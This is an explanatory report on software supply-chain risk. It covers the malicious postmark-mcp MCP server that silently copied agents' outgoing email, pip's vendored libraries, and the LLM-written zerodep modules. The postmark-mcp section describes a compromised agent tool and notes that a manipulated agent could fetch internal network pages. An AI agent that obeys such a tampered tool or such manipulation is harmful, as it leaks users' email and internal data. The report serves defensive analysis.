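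Someone who only runs a finished model needs much less. The program has to load a picture, resize it, pass it through the network, and discard duplicate boxes around the same object. Apart from the network itself, this takes perhaps 100 to 200 lines of code, plus a general-purpose image library. Ultralytics can export a trained model to a standard format that other programs can run, so the machines that use the model would not need Ultralytics installed. They would still need a third-party package, such as ONNX Runtime, to run the network.

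The machine that trains and exports the model would still have Ultralytics installed. If a company trains on one server and runs the model on two hundred cameras, the rewrite removes the package from the cameras but not from the server. That reduces the company's exposure, but the server may hold its data and cloud credentials.

For most users, waiting to install new releases would have taken less work than rewriting the packages. The three malicious versions whose publication and removal times are known were each available for less than a day, so a one-day wait would have kept them out.

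### postmark-mcp: one added line

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In 2025 Postmark put the code for an MCP server on GitHub so that AI agents could send email through the service, but it did not publish the server on npm. On September 15 someone copied the code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. The copy still named the Postmark developer who wrote the original as its author, so people could not use the author field to tell where the package came from.

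The early versions of postmark-mcp worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, published its findings on September 25. By then the uploader had deleted the package from npm, but deletion does not remove installed copies.

According to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), all the harmless versions came out within about two days. That was long enough to make the package look actively maintained, but hardly long enough for anyone to come to depend on it. This makes it hard to believe Postmark's statement that the uploader "built trust over 15 versions", or Koi's description of developers recommending the tool to their teams.

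### How many people used it

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as a separate organisation, which gave 300. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each organisation, or 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day in total. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, which is compatible with Koi's weekly figure because the package existed for only about ten days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* mentions 15,000 users, which is probably a mistake, perhaps for 1,500 or for Koi's upper estimate of daily emails.

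Even 300 organisations is likely an overestimate, because much of npm's download traffic is automatic. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every download, including those by mirrors and by robots that analyse each package. Tenable's *Download pumping* measured this in 2026 by publishing test packages that nobody had any reason to use. A package still drew about 136 downloads per version when only the version number changed.

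The version numbers of postmark-mcp ran from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, which allows for 19 versions. At Tenable's rate, robots alone would have produced nearly 2,600 downloads, well above the 1,643 on record, or about 86 per version. The comparison is rough, because there may have been fewer robots in 2025 and some version numbers may never have been published, but it means the download count is not evidence of any real users. Neither Koi nor Snyk names an organisation that lost email, so the attack matters more for how it worked than for any known damage.

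### Why this is the strongest case for a rewrite

Snyk published the whole source file of postmark-mcp. The code gives an agent four tools: one sends an email, one sends an email from a template, one lists the templates, and one fetches delivery statistics. Much of the file handles attachments, start-up checks and error messages. It also imports five npm packages, including Postmark's library and the standard toolkit for MCP servers.

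An in-house version could be much shorter. An MCP server of this kind exchanges text messages with the agent's program. It has to identify itself, list its tools and run one on request. To send an email, it passes the recipient, subject, text and an access token to Postmark over an encrypted connection. Python's standard library covers all of this, and a server that only sends plain messages would probably take about a hundred lines. The original's statistics tool already contacted Postmark with an ordinary web request instead of Postmark's library.

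A person can read all of a hundred lines of code, whether a colleague or a language model wrote them. A team writing its own code can also avoid flaws by leaving out features it doesn't need. If it never sends attachments, for example, it can omit the published file's attachment feature, which downloaded from any web address the agent supplied. Someone who tricked the agent might have used that feature to reach pages inside the company's network.

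The other reason for a rewrite is that most of the usual defences would have failed here. The malicious line was in the function that sends email, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. Restricting the server's network access would probably have stopped the thefts from LiteLLM's users, but not this one, because Postmark itself delivered the hidden copies. Snyk's advice to block the attacker's domain on the company's network has the same weakness. A person who approved each email would have seen the recipient and the text, but not the extra address, which the server added afterwards.

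Waiting three days would not have been enough, since eight days passed between the malicious release and Koi's report. Tenable, which recommends a delay of three to four days, writes that the security community typically finds malicious packages within a couple of days. That may be true of packages that steal keys or run odd programs at installation, but an email tool that sends an extra email is harder to notice. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry in a public database that scanners consult, dates from September 26, so a scanner that relied on it would have missed the package until then.

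Pinning an early version would have worked, but *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) says that people commonly run the latest version of such servers. It also points out that many people who install them are not programmers and do not review the code.

Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that anyone who had used Postmark's genuine code from GitHub would have avoided the attack. Vendoring that code would have taken minutes and been easier than rewriting it, although it would have kept the five npm dependencies. Some services have no official code. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the example of Slack, which had no official server at the time, while PyPI offered two unofficial ones with nearly identical names. A developer then has to trust a stranger's code or write the server, and writing it is not much work.

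Postmark later did some of this rewriting itself. About a year after first releasing the server, it described a new official version that replaces the company's own library with a small in-house client, which sends all requests using a function built into the JavaScript runtime. Postmark's first reason was to recognise the server's traffic in its logs, and a smaller supply chain came third. The change left three direct dependencies, each pinned to an exact version, though the pins do not cover the packages those three depend on. Postmark now has to keep the client up to date with its own service. An outside developer who wrote a similar client would have to do the same with less warning of changes, but would have less code to maintain, since the official server has grown from four tools to 24 and most users will need only a few.

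### Small wrappers and large frameworks

postmark-mcp was easy to replace because Postmark's servers do the hard work. The package is a wrapper, which puts a request into the right form and passes it on. A client for a single model provider is the same sort of program. The developer can check a new wrapper against the live service, and it makes little difference if it runs slowly, because most of the time goes on waiting for an answer. PyTorch does the hard work itself, on the user's own machine, in compiled code whose speed is the reason for using it. Ultralytics has some of both, and the part that a user can replace is roughly the part that wraps PyTorch.

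Length is only a rough guide to which kind a package is. A short package can do something easy to get wrong, such as encryption, and a wrapper can grow until it resembles LiteLLM's proxy.

Replaceable packages are not always the most dangerous. The torchtriton package stole login keys and personal files, while postmark-mcp stole only emails, though these can contain password resets.

These three incidents were picked for their differences, so they cannot show how often attackers choose wrappers over frameworks, but they do suggest where a team should focus its effort. A team that trains models and lets an agent email the results could replace its email MCP server in a day and no longer have to trust the account that publishes it. It would still install PyTorch, and the rewritten server would not have protected it from the PyTorch compromise in December 2022. For PyTorch, it would have to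 control which index each package comes from and which exact files the installer accepts.

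## pip's copied libraries: what it costs to own code that others wrote

Vendoring, or keeping a copy of a package's source code in your own project, falls between depending on a package and rewriting it. pip has carried copies of other people's libraries for more than a decade, and its public records give a good idea of the work involved.

### Why pip carries copies

pip's developers originally wrote almost everything they needed themselves, according to pip's *Vendoring Policy*. That included code for checking a website's identity over an encrypted connection, which Python's standard library could not do at the time. Their code had bugs much like those in requests and urllib3, two popular libraries for sending web requests, and each project had to find and fix them separately. From version 1.5, pip's developers began replacing their own code with existing libraries.

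So pip had already tried in-house code and given up much of it, partly for security. The standard library now includes the missing check, so someone writing a small web client today could avoid that mistake.

Ordinary dependencies would not have worked well for an installer. If pip depended on requests and the installed copy broke, pip would stop working, and the user could not use it to reinstall requests. A Python environment also normally holds only one version of each package, so if pip needed a recent version of requests, nobody could install an older one alongside it. The tools that set up new Python environments also run pip before installing anything else.

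Few other programs have these problems. pip's developers manage the copies with a special tool. The tool's README, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, advises against using it for other PyPI packages.

Copying libraries also protects pip's users from malicious releases, though pip's policy doesn't list this among its reasons. Users get new versions of the copied libraries only when pip puts out a main release, about every three months. A malicious version of requests would reach them only if nobody noticed it between the day pip's developers copied it and the next pip release. By comparison, PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours.

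### Keeping the copies up to date

pip carries more than a dozen libraries. Besides requests and urllib3, they include certifi, a list of the authorities that vouch for websites, and resolvelib, which helps pip find compatible package versions. Under the policy, each copy must be a version released on PyPI, in plain Python with no compiled code. Developers may change it only as far as copying requires. They must record its exact version in a shared list and keep every local change as a separate patch.

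Most of the patches redirect imports. For example, CacheControl, which stores downloads for reuse, normally imports whichever version of requests the user has installed, but pip's patch makes it import pip's own copy.

To update a library, a developer changes its version number in the list and runs the tool, which downloads the new code and reapplies the patches. If the code around a patch has changed, the patch may not apply, in which case the update fails. The developer must then rewrite the patch and run the tool again. pip's *Changelog* (2026) lists eight updated libraries in the July 2026 release. pip's developers also remove copies it no longer needs, and pip uses the standard library's reader for TOML, a configuration format, on versions of Python that have one.

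Many Linux distributions have rules against bundled copies and prefer all programs to share one copy of a library, so that a single fix covers them all. Debian used to remove pip's copies and package each library separately. Debian's *Considering letting python-pip use vendored dependencies* (2021) calls this messy, because pip also has to run inside isolated environments with their own sets of libraries. It asks the security team whether pip could keep its copies.

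### One flaw, from urllib3 to pip

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the program to a different address. Some programs refuse redirects so that an attacker cannot send them to a private page inside a company's network. In June 2025 urllib3's developers disclosed that one way of switching redirects off did not work. They fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-50181, in version 2.5.0. GitLab lists all earlier versions as affected, including the 1.26 series that pip carried.

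pip could not simply move to 2.5.0, because version 2 of urllib3 refuses to run with old releases of OpenSSL, the encryption library that Python uses. Most people who run into this can go back to an older urllib3. A pip user could not, because the copy is part of pip, and replacing pip with an older version requires a working pip. The developer di (2024), in *Upgrade to urllib3 to v2.x.x*, had asked for the newer series a year earlier, and another developer replied that it would have to wait until pip dropped support for Python 3.9.

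urllib3's developers did not offer a fix for the old series either. Their advisory, which Fluid Attacks' *CVE 2025 50181* (2025) reproduces, invited organisations that wanted continued support for version 1 to discuss sponsorship.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2025 | The flaw becomes public | 0 |
| June 26, 2025 | Ubuntu patches the copy inside its pip package | 8 |
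| September 11, 2025 | Fedora 41 does the same | 85 |
| April 26, 2026 | pip 26.1 moves to urllib3 2.6.3 | 312 |

The first date comes from the US vulnerability database, NVD (2025), and the Linux dates come from CIRCL (2025) and Fedora (2025). In the meantime, three main releases of pip included the old copy.

The delay probably harmed nobody, because pip uses urllib3 through requests. According to the official description, MITRE's *CVE 2025 50181* (2025), programs that do this are not affected by default. If the flaw had been serious for pip, pip's developers could have patched the old copy by hand, as Ubuntu and Fedora did. But they would have had to write and test the patch themselves, because the library's own developers had moved on to newer versions.

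### What scanners make of a copy

A scanner that reads only a project's list of dependencies will miss a library copied into the project's code, because that library isn't on the list. One computer can easily hold two copies of urllib3, one that a project installed and one inside pip. Updating the project's copy doesn't update pip's. Since July 2026, pip has included a machine-readable list of its copied libraries, which should help scanners find them.

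Finding pip's copy of a library can lead to false alarms. In December 2025, urllib3 2.6.0 fixed two flaws in how it unpacks compressed data. According to its release notes, a malicious server could send a small response that expanded enormously, or one compressed so many times that unpacking it used up the computer's resources. pip's copy contained the flawed code, and on January 8, 2026, a high-severity ticket was filed against Fedora's pip package (Del Bello, 2026, *CVE-2025-66471 python-pip*).

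Lumír Balhar, a Fedora developer, closed the ticket six days later as not a bug. pip requests uncompressed files and disables urllib3's decompression, because the file's hash must be checked against the original bytes. Balhar also tested pip against a server that sent compressed data anyway. pip saved the data unchanged and then failed to open it as a package, without running the flawed code.

Balhar and a colleague closed at least four tickets about these flaws that afternoon, including two from Alexander B (2026). They gave the same short explanation each time, but somebody who knew pip well had to work it out.

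Ubuntu, by contrast, patched the copy, warning in *USN-8344-1* that an attacker could possibly use the same flaws to make pip consume excessive resources. Balhar's conclusion seems more reliable, since he tested pip itself. Ubuntu then had to issue a second update, *USN-8344-2*, titled "pip regression", because the first had broken something. The first update also covered other flaws, so the urllib3 patches may not have caused the regression.

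### Copies that nobody tracks

pip's developers know exactly what they have copied, which is unusual. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, looked for identical files across about 108 million open-source projects. They found that 80% of the projects contained at least one file that had appeared in another project first. The method misses any copy that someone has edited, but it also counts images and files that a tool generates identically in many projects. Copying is clearly common, though the figure says little about how much of it matters for security.

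In JavaScript, the share of files that other projects copied fell faster after npm appeared in 2010, and levelled off in 2013. Jahanshahi and colleagues caution that this is only an illustration, but people probably copy less when installing a package is easy. If so, removing packages could bring back some of the problems that package managers reduced.

*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 690,500 copying events. Only about 10% of vendored copies included a record of their source, and about 2% a record of the version. The search covered only part of each copied file, so the real figures are probably somewhat higher. Still, most maintainers who read about a new flaw in a library would have trouble telling whether their copy had it.

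He and colleagues then searched for projects that had copied the vulnerable files behind 15,732 published flaws. They found 17,314 cases, 88% of them in vendored libraries. In 44% of the vendored cases, the project later adopted the exact fixed file. In 83%, somebody at least changed the vulnerable file, though perhaps for an unrelated reason. The other 17% showed no sign of a repair.

The median delay between the original fix and a change to the vendored file was 677 days, more than twice as long as pip took. This figure understates the delay because it leaves out copies that nobody ever repaired. But some projects may have copied an old file after the fix came out, and their delay is overstated because it is counted from before they had the file. Some of the flaws were probably also harmless in the projects that copied them, as in pip.

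PointCloudLibrary, which processes 3D scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib, and a flaw in that code went unpatched for nearly nine years. Even a prompt fix can be slow to reach users. The mapping library GDAL updated its copy of the image library LibTIFF three days after a security fix, but the change took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

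Earlier studies found the same problem in other settings. One by Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, cited by He and colleagues, found 6,292 npm packages containing an undeclared copy of another package. Of these, 207 had known vulnerabilities that npm's own scanner could not detect. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) examined forks, which are copies of whole projects that other people develop separately. Many had flaws that would have been easy to fix but lacked the people to fix them.

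The reasons for copying may make this worse. Among vendored copies with a clear explanation, He and colleagues found that about 70% were made because the original was broken or its developers were too slow to respond. A developer who copies a library to change it has to reapply those changes with every later update, as pip does with its patches, and most projects have no tool for this.

### Cox's case for checking dependencies

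Russ Cox, who helped build the dependency system for Google's programming language Go, thinks developers should examine a package before they depend on it. Cox's *Surviving Software Dependencies* (2019) describes the risk as the harm from each possible bad outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all such outcomes. A bad package in a hobby project may waste an afternoon, but the same package on a company's server could expose customer data, so the company should do much more checking.

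Cox recommends reading some of the package's code, running its tests, and checking its bug reports and history of security flaws. The developer should then write new tests for the functions the project uses and rerun them before each upgrade. If the package still seems risky, the developer can isolate it in a sandbox or avoid it.

Cox's own example is Google Code Search, which needed a library for matching patterns in text. PCRE was the obvious choice, but Google's security team warned that it had a history of memory errors. In one basic test, a search tool built on PCRE was also 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. The developers first planned to put the riskiest part of PCRE in a sandbox, then to rewrite that part, and eventually replaced the whole library with RE2, which is now a public library. The rewrite succeeded, but the developers were experts and had tested PCRE carefully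 first.

Cox suggests that someone who needs only a tiny part of a package copy that part and take responsibility for its bugs. Go programmers have a proverb for this: "A little copying is better than a little dependency." In *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks*, Valsorda (2022) writes that Go developers prefer small dependency trees, which the language's large standard library makes practical. The proverb is about small amounts of code, so it offers little support for copying a library the size of urllib3, which handles data from strangers' servers and needs regular security fixes.

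Cox also argues that upgrading late is usually riskier than upgrading quickly, provided the project has good tests. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a framework for building websites, fixed a serious flaw, and within three days attackers were exploiting the flaw against the credit bureau Equifax. Equifax missed some of its servers when it looked for the flaw, and attackers later stole the details of 148 million people. A release delay can exempt security fixes, as Dependabot's does, but a vendored copy gets no fixes until somebody updates it.

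Few people follow all of this advice. Cox admits to having taken only some of these steps, for some dependencies.

### What a copy or a rewrite gives up

A vendored copy keeps out later fixes as well as later malicious releases, and it preserves any flaw or backdoor already in the code. If a project had vendored one of the bad xz-utils releases, a clean new release would not have removed the backdoor from its copy.

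Pinning a package by its hash protects against new releases as well as vendoring does, and scanners and automatic updaters can still detect the package. So vendoring is worth the extra work mainly when a project needs to change the code or keep it available if the original is deleted. In 2016, left-pad's author deleted the eight-line npm package and broke the builds of most people using Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser.

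Rewriting a package removes the old code, including any backdoor in it, but the new code is no longer covered by public warnings. An advisory about urllib3 applies to pip's copy even if a scanner misses the copy, and a developer can look up the version and check. No public advisory will cover a flaw in a company's private web client. Ding and Stevens count no known vulnerabilities in their rewritten libraries, but they counted only flaws in third-party packages, so the result had to be zero. Popular packages also get more outside scrutiny than private code, which is rarely reviewed by outsiders, and that scrutiny now includes audits run by AI.

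The original package's advisories remain useful after a rewrite, because someone solving the same problem can easily make the same mistake, as pip's early developers did. If an in-house client unpacks compressed responses, its owner should read about urllib3's decompression flaws and test the client for them. Singla and Davis recommend monitoring the original package for generated code, which does not receive later fixes automatically. The owner has to do this without scanner alerts, because the package no longer appears in the project.

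## zerodep: 44 Python libraries rewritten with the standard library

zerodep, a public collection of Python modules, goes a step further than vendoring. Its modules take over the work of popular packages using only the standard library. Peng Ding of the University of Chicago develops it with the help of language models. Ding and Stevens describe it in a paper that they first posted in May 2026 and revised in October.

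Several of the 44 modules the paper covers do jobs that most AI tools need, such as sending web requests, reading streamed answers and retrying failed requests. Ding and Stevens left out numerical libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, which depend on fast compiled code.

### The rules

A zerodep module may import only the standard library. It must fit in a single file, so that a user can copy it into a project and read it there. It should offer the same functions as the package it replaces, so that existing programs can switch to it easily. It must match that package's behaviour before anyone works on its speed.

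Some zerodep modules still depend on others. According to the project's *Module Overview*, the module for agent skills uses a search module and one called frontmatter, which uses the module that reads YAML, a format for settings files. This is a small case of transitive dependency, though all the modules come from one project.

Copying a package's whole interface can also take a lot of code. The web client had 2,592 lines in May because it reproduces much of httpx, the general-purpose package that LiteLLM uses for web requests. That is far more than a basic client for one model provider needs. According to zerodep's *Design & Architecture*, the largest modules, including the web client and the YAML reader, need more careful review than the small ones.

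### From specification to release

For each module, the developer first writes a specification that lists the package to replace, the functions to reproduce, and anything the module will leave out. The developer then freezes the specification so that nobody can quietly change the goal later to suit the code.

A language model writes the code in one session and the tests in a separate one. If it wrote both in the same session, it could misread the specification and then write tests that repeat the mistake.

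The next step is differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to the new module and the reference library and compares the outputs. The inputs include ordinary cases, empty and malformed ones, and oddities of each format. For example, YAML has several ways to write "no value", and the module has to recognise them all.

When a test fails, the error goes back to the model, which gets a limited number of attempts to repair the code. According to the May version of the paper, simple modules usually needed one to three rounds and medium ones two to five. For the largest modules, the developer had to design the structure before the model could help much. After the repairs, reviewers check the code against the specification. Finally, the developer reads the result, fixes any remaining problems and releases the module.

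The workflow is partly a response to the poor results of asking a model to write a whole library at once. Ding and Stevens cite Commit0, a benchmark in which models passed about 80% of the tests for simple libraries but fewer than 20% for medium ones. Those models are now well out of date. But Ding and Stevens found that a more precise specification improved compatibility more than a stronger model did, and better models won't remove the need to decide what a replacement should do.

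At first, reviewers who saw only the code changes suggested new behaviour that nobody had asked for, and the model adopted it. Ding and Stevens then allowed reviewers to report only breaches of the specification and problems with code quality, and compared the two approaches on matched modules.

| | Open review | Review tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per module | 19–34 | 4–5 |
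| Findings that block a release | 7 | 0–1 |
| Change in compatibility with outside tests | −5.5 percentage points | 0 |

The last row is a good reason to tie review to the specification. The drop in findings is harder to interpret, because some of the missing findings may have been real problems that were now out of scope. For example, if the specification for a web client sets no limit on response size, a reviewer who notices this can only refer it to the developer. In these runs, the reviewers raised no concerns about the specifications. The specifications may have been complete, or reviewers checking code against a document may seldom question the document itself. A team that copies this workflow should therefore write its security requirements into the specification from the start.

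### What the security figures count

Ding and Stevens measured what a project would stop depending on if it switched to zerodep. The 39 reference libraries they examined bring in 88 packages with 1.46 million lines of code, and 128 accounts can publish those packages. None of the packages had a known vulnerability at the pinned versions. Zerodep brings in no packages, so its figures for dependency code, publishing accounts and known vulnerabilities in dependencies are also zero.

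All four figures, not just the one for vulnerabilities, are zero by definition, because a module no longer counts as a third-party package once a user copies it into a project. Even the line count excludes the modules' own code.

In a fairer comparison, zerodep is still smaller than the packages it replaces. The module sizes in the May version add up to more than 31,000 lines, although zerodep's *Changelog* (2026) gives higher figures for a few of the same modules. Even if the true total is twice as high, it is less than 5% of the code in those packages. The modules are smaller partly because many leave out features of the originals, but leaving out that code also removes any flaws it contained.

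The vulnerability count, zero on both sides, describes a single moment. Since the September release, the project has had to update Pillow, the image library it uses for comparison, because of 39 open security advisories, four of them critical. Someone who used zerodep's PNG module instead of Pillow would have had none of those flaws in their project, an advantage the count does not show. Someone would have to examine the PNG module separately to find any flaws of its own.

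No ordinary project uses all 39 libraries either. A project that replaces only PyYAML, the usual YAML reader, removes one package, because PyYAML doesn't need any others. Some replacements remove nothing. For example, a project that swaps httpx for zerodep's client but keeps LiteLLM will still install httpx, because LiteLLM depends on it.

Ding and Stevens acknowledge that counts of packages, accounts and lines are proxies for risk. In the count of 128 accounts, a well-protected account counts the same as one with a stolen password. The count also omits anything that can affect a release but isn't a package the project imports, such as Trivy in the March attack on LiteLLM.

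The figures are useful for comparing two ways of building the same program. A version that needs 20 packages from 30 publishers gives attackers more accounts to try than a version that needs one package from one publisher. But halving the number of accounts doesn't necessarily halve the risk, because attackers choose their targets and may direct most of their attempts at a few popular packages.

### A new author to trust

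A user who copies a zerodep module trusts its author and repository instead of the original package's publishers. According to zerodep's *CLI Tool*, the tool that copies the files downloads them from GitHub, or from one of two mirrors if GitHub is unavailable. zerodep records a hash of each module, but it keeps the hashes in the same repository as the modules, so an attacker who could change a module there could also change its hash.

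The tool's update command downloads the latest version of a module and overwrites the user's copy without asking for confirmation. Since September, one command has been able to update every outdated module. A team that ran it automatically without reviewing the changes would be exposed much as a team that installs unpinned packages is. The tool is also available from PyPI, and installing it that way adds a third-party package.

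Otherwise, copying a module has the same advantages as vendoring a package, and any change to the copy shows up in the project's own history, where a colleague can read it first. Trusting one upstream project instead of dozens gives attackers fewer accounts to target, but one stolen account could affect every module.

A team can avoid depending on the new publisher by using zerodep's workflow instead of its modules. It would write its own specification, have a model write the code, and test that code against the reference library on a development machine. The reference library would still be installed there, so it would be sensible to run the tests in an isolated environment without credentials. The team would also have to do all the testing that has already been done for zerodep's users.

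### Compiled code sets the limit

Ding and Stevens timed the modules against the packages they replace and counted any result within a factor of two as parity. In their results from May, they report 19 modules as faster, 11 at parity, 6 as slower and 8 as mixed.

| Module | Package it replaces | Speed compared with that package |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | tenacity | 37 times faster |
| Web client | httpx | 18–32 times faster |
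| YAML reader | PyYAML | 6–7 times faster |
| PNG images | Pillow | 7–45 times slower |
| Protocol Buffers | google-protobuf | 6–72 times slower |
| AES encryption in plain Python | PyCryptodome | 300–17,000 times slower |

The faster modules save time by running less code. Popular packages support plug-ins, many settings and several ways of sending data, and each call passes through code for all of these. A module written for common uses can skip most of it. The speed gain rarely matters in a program that spends most of its time waiting for a language model's answer.

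The cases where the rewrite was slower are more useful for deciding what to replace. Packages such as Pillow and PyCryptodome do their heaviest work in C, which a compiler turns into processor instructions. Ordinary Python code runs through an interpreter, which has to decode each operation every time it runs. This extra work is acceptable in a program that performs a few hundred operations per request, but not in one that performs millions.

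AES, the most widely used encryption standard, for example, splits a message into 16-byte blocks and puts each through at least ten rounds of substituting and mixing. A 64-kilobyte file has about 4,000 blocks, and a Python program has to handle their bytes one by one in every round. In zerodep's *AES Benchmark* (2026), this takes about a quarter of a second in the simplest mode, while PyCryptodome takes about 21 millionths of a second. For a 13-byte message, plain Python is only about nine times slower, so it may be fast enough for a short token, but a 10-megabyte file would take about 40 seconds.

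PNG images cause a similar problem. A PNG file usually stores each byte as its difference from neighbouring bytes, then compresses the result. Python's standard library can decompress it quickly because its zlib module wraps compiled code, but the library has no function for adding the differences back. A Python loop has to do that, and a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million bytes. Slow decoding can also be a security problem, because it makes a server easier to overload.

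A developer can sometimes move the work back into compiled code without adding a package. zerodep's module for BMP, a simpler image format, used to swap the colours of each pixel in a loop. The project replaced the loop with a built-in Python operation that handles many bytes at once, which made the module more than 40 times faster, though still about five times slower than Pillow. This approach suits PNG less well, because many of the differences stored in a PNG depend on the previous byte.

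For AES, zerodep avoids the loop by calling the OpenSSL library that Python already uses. The paper says zerodep starts a separate program to do this, but the project's documentation says it calls the library directly. The documentation must be right, because encrypting a short message takes about seven millionths of a second, and starting a program takes far longer. OpenSSL makes the module slightly faster than PyCryptodome in most tests. The method works only when a suitable library is already on the machine, so zerodep can't use it for Protocol Buffers, a compact data format from Google.

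The May version's table counts the web client twice among the 19 faster modules and lists the encryption module as both faster and slower. The 19 also include the web server and the logging module, which are less than twice as fast and so should count as parity under the paper's own definition. The table marks only one module as mixed and omits nine others, so most of the eight "mixed" modules may never have been compared for speed.

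Two of the parity results also come from faulty benchmarks. zerodep's dotenv module, which loads settings and keys from a file, and its frontmatter module have the same names as the packages they replace. According to the changelog, the benchmarks for both had loaded zerodep's code on each side, so they compared it with itself. The paper gives both a ratio of about 1.0 and explains that such simple work takes the same time. These measurements are no evidence for that explanation, though it may be true. None of this affects the main result, because gaps of several hundred times do not depend on how the table counts modules.

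### The project's own tests and other people's

All 44 modules pass their own tests, but those tests follow the same specifications as the code, so they can miss anything the specifications leave out. Ding and Stevens also tried human-written test suites that the workflow had not used, and the results varied widely.

| Module | What it does | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| yaml | reads and writes YAML | 67 of 67 |
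| dotenv | loads settings and keys from a file | 53 of 56 |
| markdown | turns lightly formatted text into HTML | 80 of 110 |
| retry | repeats an operation that failed | 7 of 36 |
| filelock | stops two programs using a file at once | 0 of 13 |

Many tests failed because of mismatched names. A test imports a function by name, and if the function has a different name in the module, the test fails before running any of the module's code. These mismatches affected 33 of 40 modules, because most of the specifications did not set the names. Ding and Stevens treat this as an omission from the specifications, not a defect in behaviour. Similarly, they say retry and filelock met their own specifications but scored low because their interfaces differed from those the tests were written for.

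This explanation is reasonable, and naming errors are fairly harmless because the program usually stops with an error the first time someone runs it. But the modules are supposed to offer the same functions as the originals, and for most of those tested, a developer would have to edit the program before it worked. Sometimes the edits go beyond changing names. zerodep's validate module replaces pydantic, a popular package for checking data. Pydantic users describe their data with a special class, while validate works with Python's own data types, so switching means rewriting those descriptions.

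A test that fails because of a name also doesn't show how the code behaves, so filelock's score of zero doesn't show whether its locks work. A faulty lock could go unnoticed for months, until two programs happened to write to the same file at the same moment.

Most of the tests for markdown and dotenv ran and passed, so the failures are probably differences in behaviour. Some of the differences in markdown were likely deliberate, because the module covers only part of the standard format. Such differences are harder to notice than a wrong name, because the program keeps running and produces slightly different output. On a website that displays text from strangers, a difference in how the converter handles embedded HTML could let someone run a script in other readers' browsers. The scores don't show that zerodep's module has this flaw, but a developer would want to test for it before using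 the module on such a site.

### Flaws found since the paper

Neither the paper nor zerodep's documentation mentions a security audit, and the changelog contains no security advisories for any of the modules. The lack of advisories is only weak evidence that the modules are safe, because someone has to look for flaws before any can be reported. The changelog does describe many ordinary bugs, some of which could affect security.

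The most worrying flaw was in validate, whose purpose is to reject bad data. Python programmers can write `int | str` to mean that a value must be a number or text. Until September 2026, validate did not recognise this notation and silently accepted any value. The flaw had apparently been there since the first release in March, so the module would have had it when Ding and Stevens reported in May that every module passed its tests. Differential testing finds only the errors that its inputs trigger, but Pydantic understands the notation, so a single differential test using it would have exposed the flaw.

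Another changelog entry concerns zerodep's web client. Web clients often keep a connection open and reuse it. Developers can tell zerodep's client not to check a website's identity, which is sometimes useful in testing. According to the changelog, the client now keeps connections made without this check separate from requests that require it. This implies that an earlier version could have sent a request over an unchecked connection even though the developer had left the check on. It is unclear whether this ever happened.

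When the server closed the connection early, the same client could return a partial response as if it were complete. It now raises an error. Before June, it also dropped some kinds of form data without warning. Bugs like these usually cause confusion rather than a break-in, but a program that receives only half of a list of blocked users may let in the users missing from it.

toon, a module for a compact data format meant for language models, offers a useful comparison between two kinds of test. It had passed its own suite when the project first ran the format's official tests, of which it passed 350 out of 564. It now passes all of them. Some of the failures probably reflected recent changes to the format, but in other cases the module had accepted invalid data without complaint. Where a format has an official test suite, a developer should run it as well as comparing outputs with an existing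 library.

Modules can also interfere with other code. Some change the list of folders that Python searches for imports so that they can find each other, and zerodep's *Internal Conventions* warns that this may conflict with a user's own code. Several also have the same name as the package they replace. If a project contains zerodep's yaml.py and also installs a package that needs PyYAML, that package may import zerodep's file instead, which supports only the common parts of YAML. Similar mix-ups occurred in the project's own benchmarks with dotenv and frontmatter. A developer can avoid most of them by keeping copied modules in a separate folder and importing them under that folder's name.

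The project fixes these bugs and explains them openly, and its test suite has grown to 8,805 tests. Most in-house code has no such public record, though its flaws may be just as common. But a fix helps only those who update their copies. The changelog also lists the validate fix as an ordinary bug fix and the web client fix as part of a new feature, so a user watching for security fixes could easily miss both. zerodep's *FAQ* advises people to check whether the tests cover their own needs before they use a module in production.

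### Encryption that passes every test

Two correct implementations of AES produce the same output from the same key and message, so AES is well suited to differential testing. A module that passes very likely has the arithmetic right, but it can still be insecure.

The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts every 16-byte block separately. Identical message blocks therefore become identical encrypted blocks, and someone who intercepts the encrypted text can see where the message repeats. An image encrypted this way often remains recognisable. zerodep's *AES Encryption* warns against using ECB for structured data, but the module offers it because the original package does. Its ECB output must contain these repetitions to pass the tests.

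Other modes need a nonce, a value that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. In CTR mode, the cipher turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bytes S and combines it with the message P using XOR, an operation that cancels itself out when applied twice. If a program uses the same key and nonce for two messages, it produces

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

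Anyone who intercepts both encrypted messages can combine them to remove the stream, leaving a mixture of the two original messages. If they can guess part of one message, they can read the matching part of the other. In GCM, the mode zerodep recommends, reusing a nonce can also let an attacker forge messages.

PyCryptodome generates a random nonce if the developer doesn't supply one. zerodep never does, so a developer who switches has to generate it. The documentation explains how, but a developer in a hurry might use a fixed value, and the program would still appear to work. Differential testing cannot catch the loss of this safeguard, because the tester has to give both versions the same nonce to compare their outputs.

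Timing leaks are another problem that checking outputs cannot detect. AES software often looks up values in tables, and the time each lookup takes can depend on the secret key. Researchers have recovered keys from some C implementations by measuring these differences. The Python interpreter adds irregular delays that probably make the attack harder, but only a specific test or an expert review could establish that.

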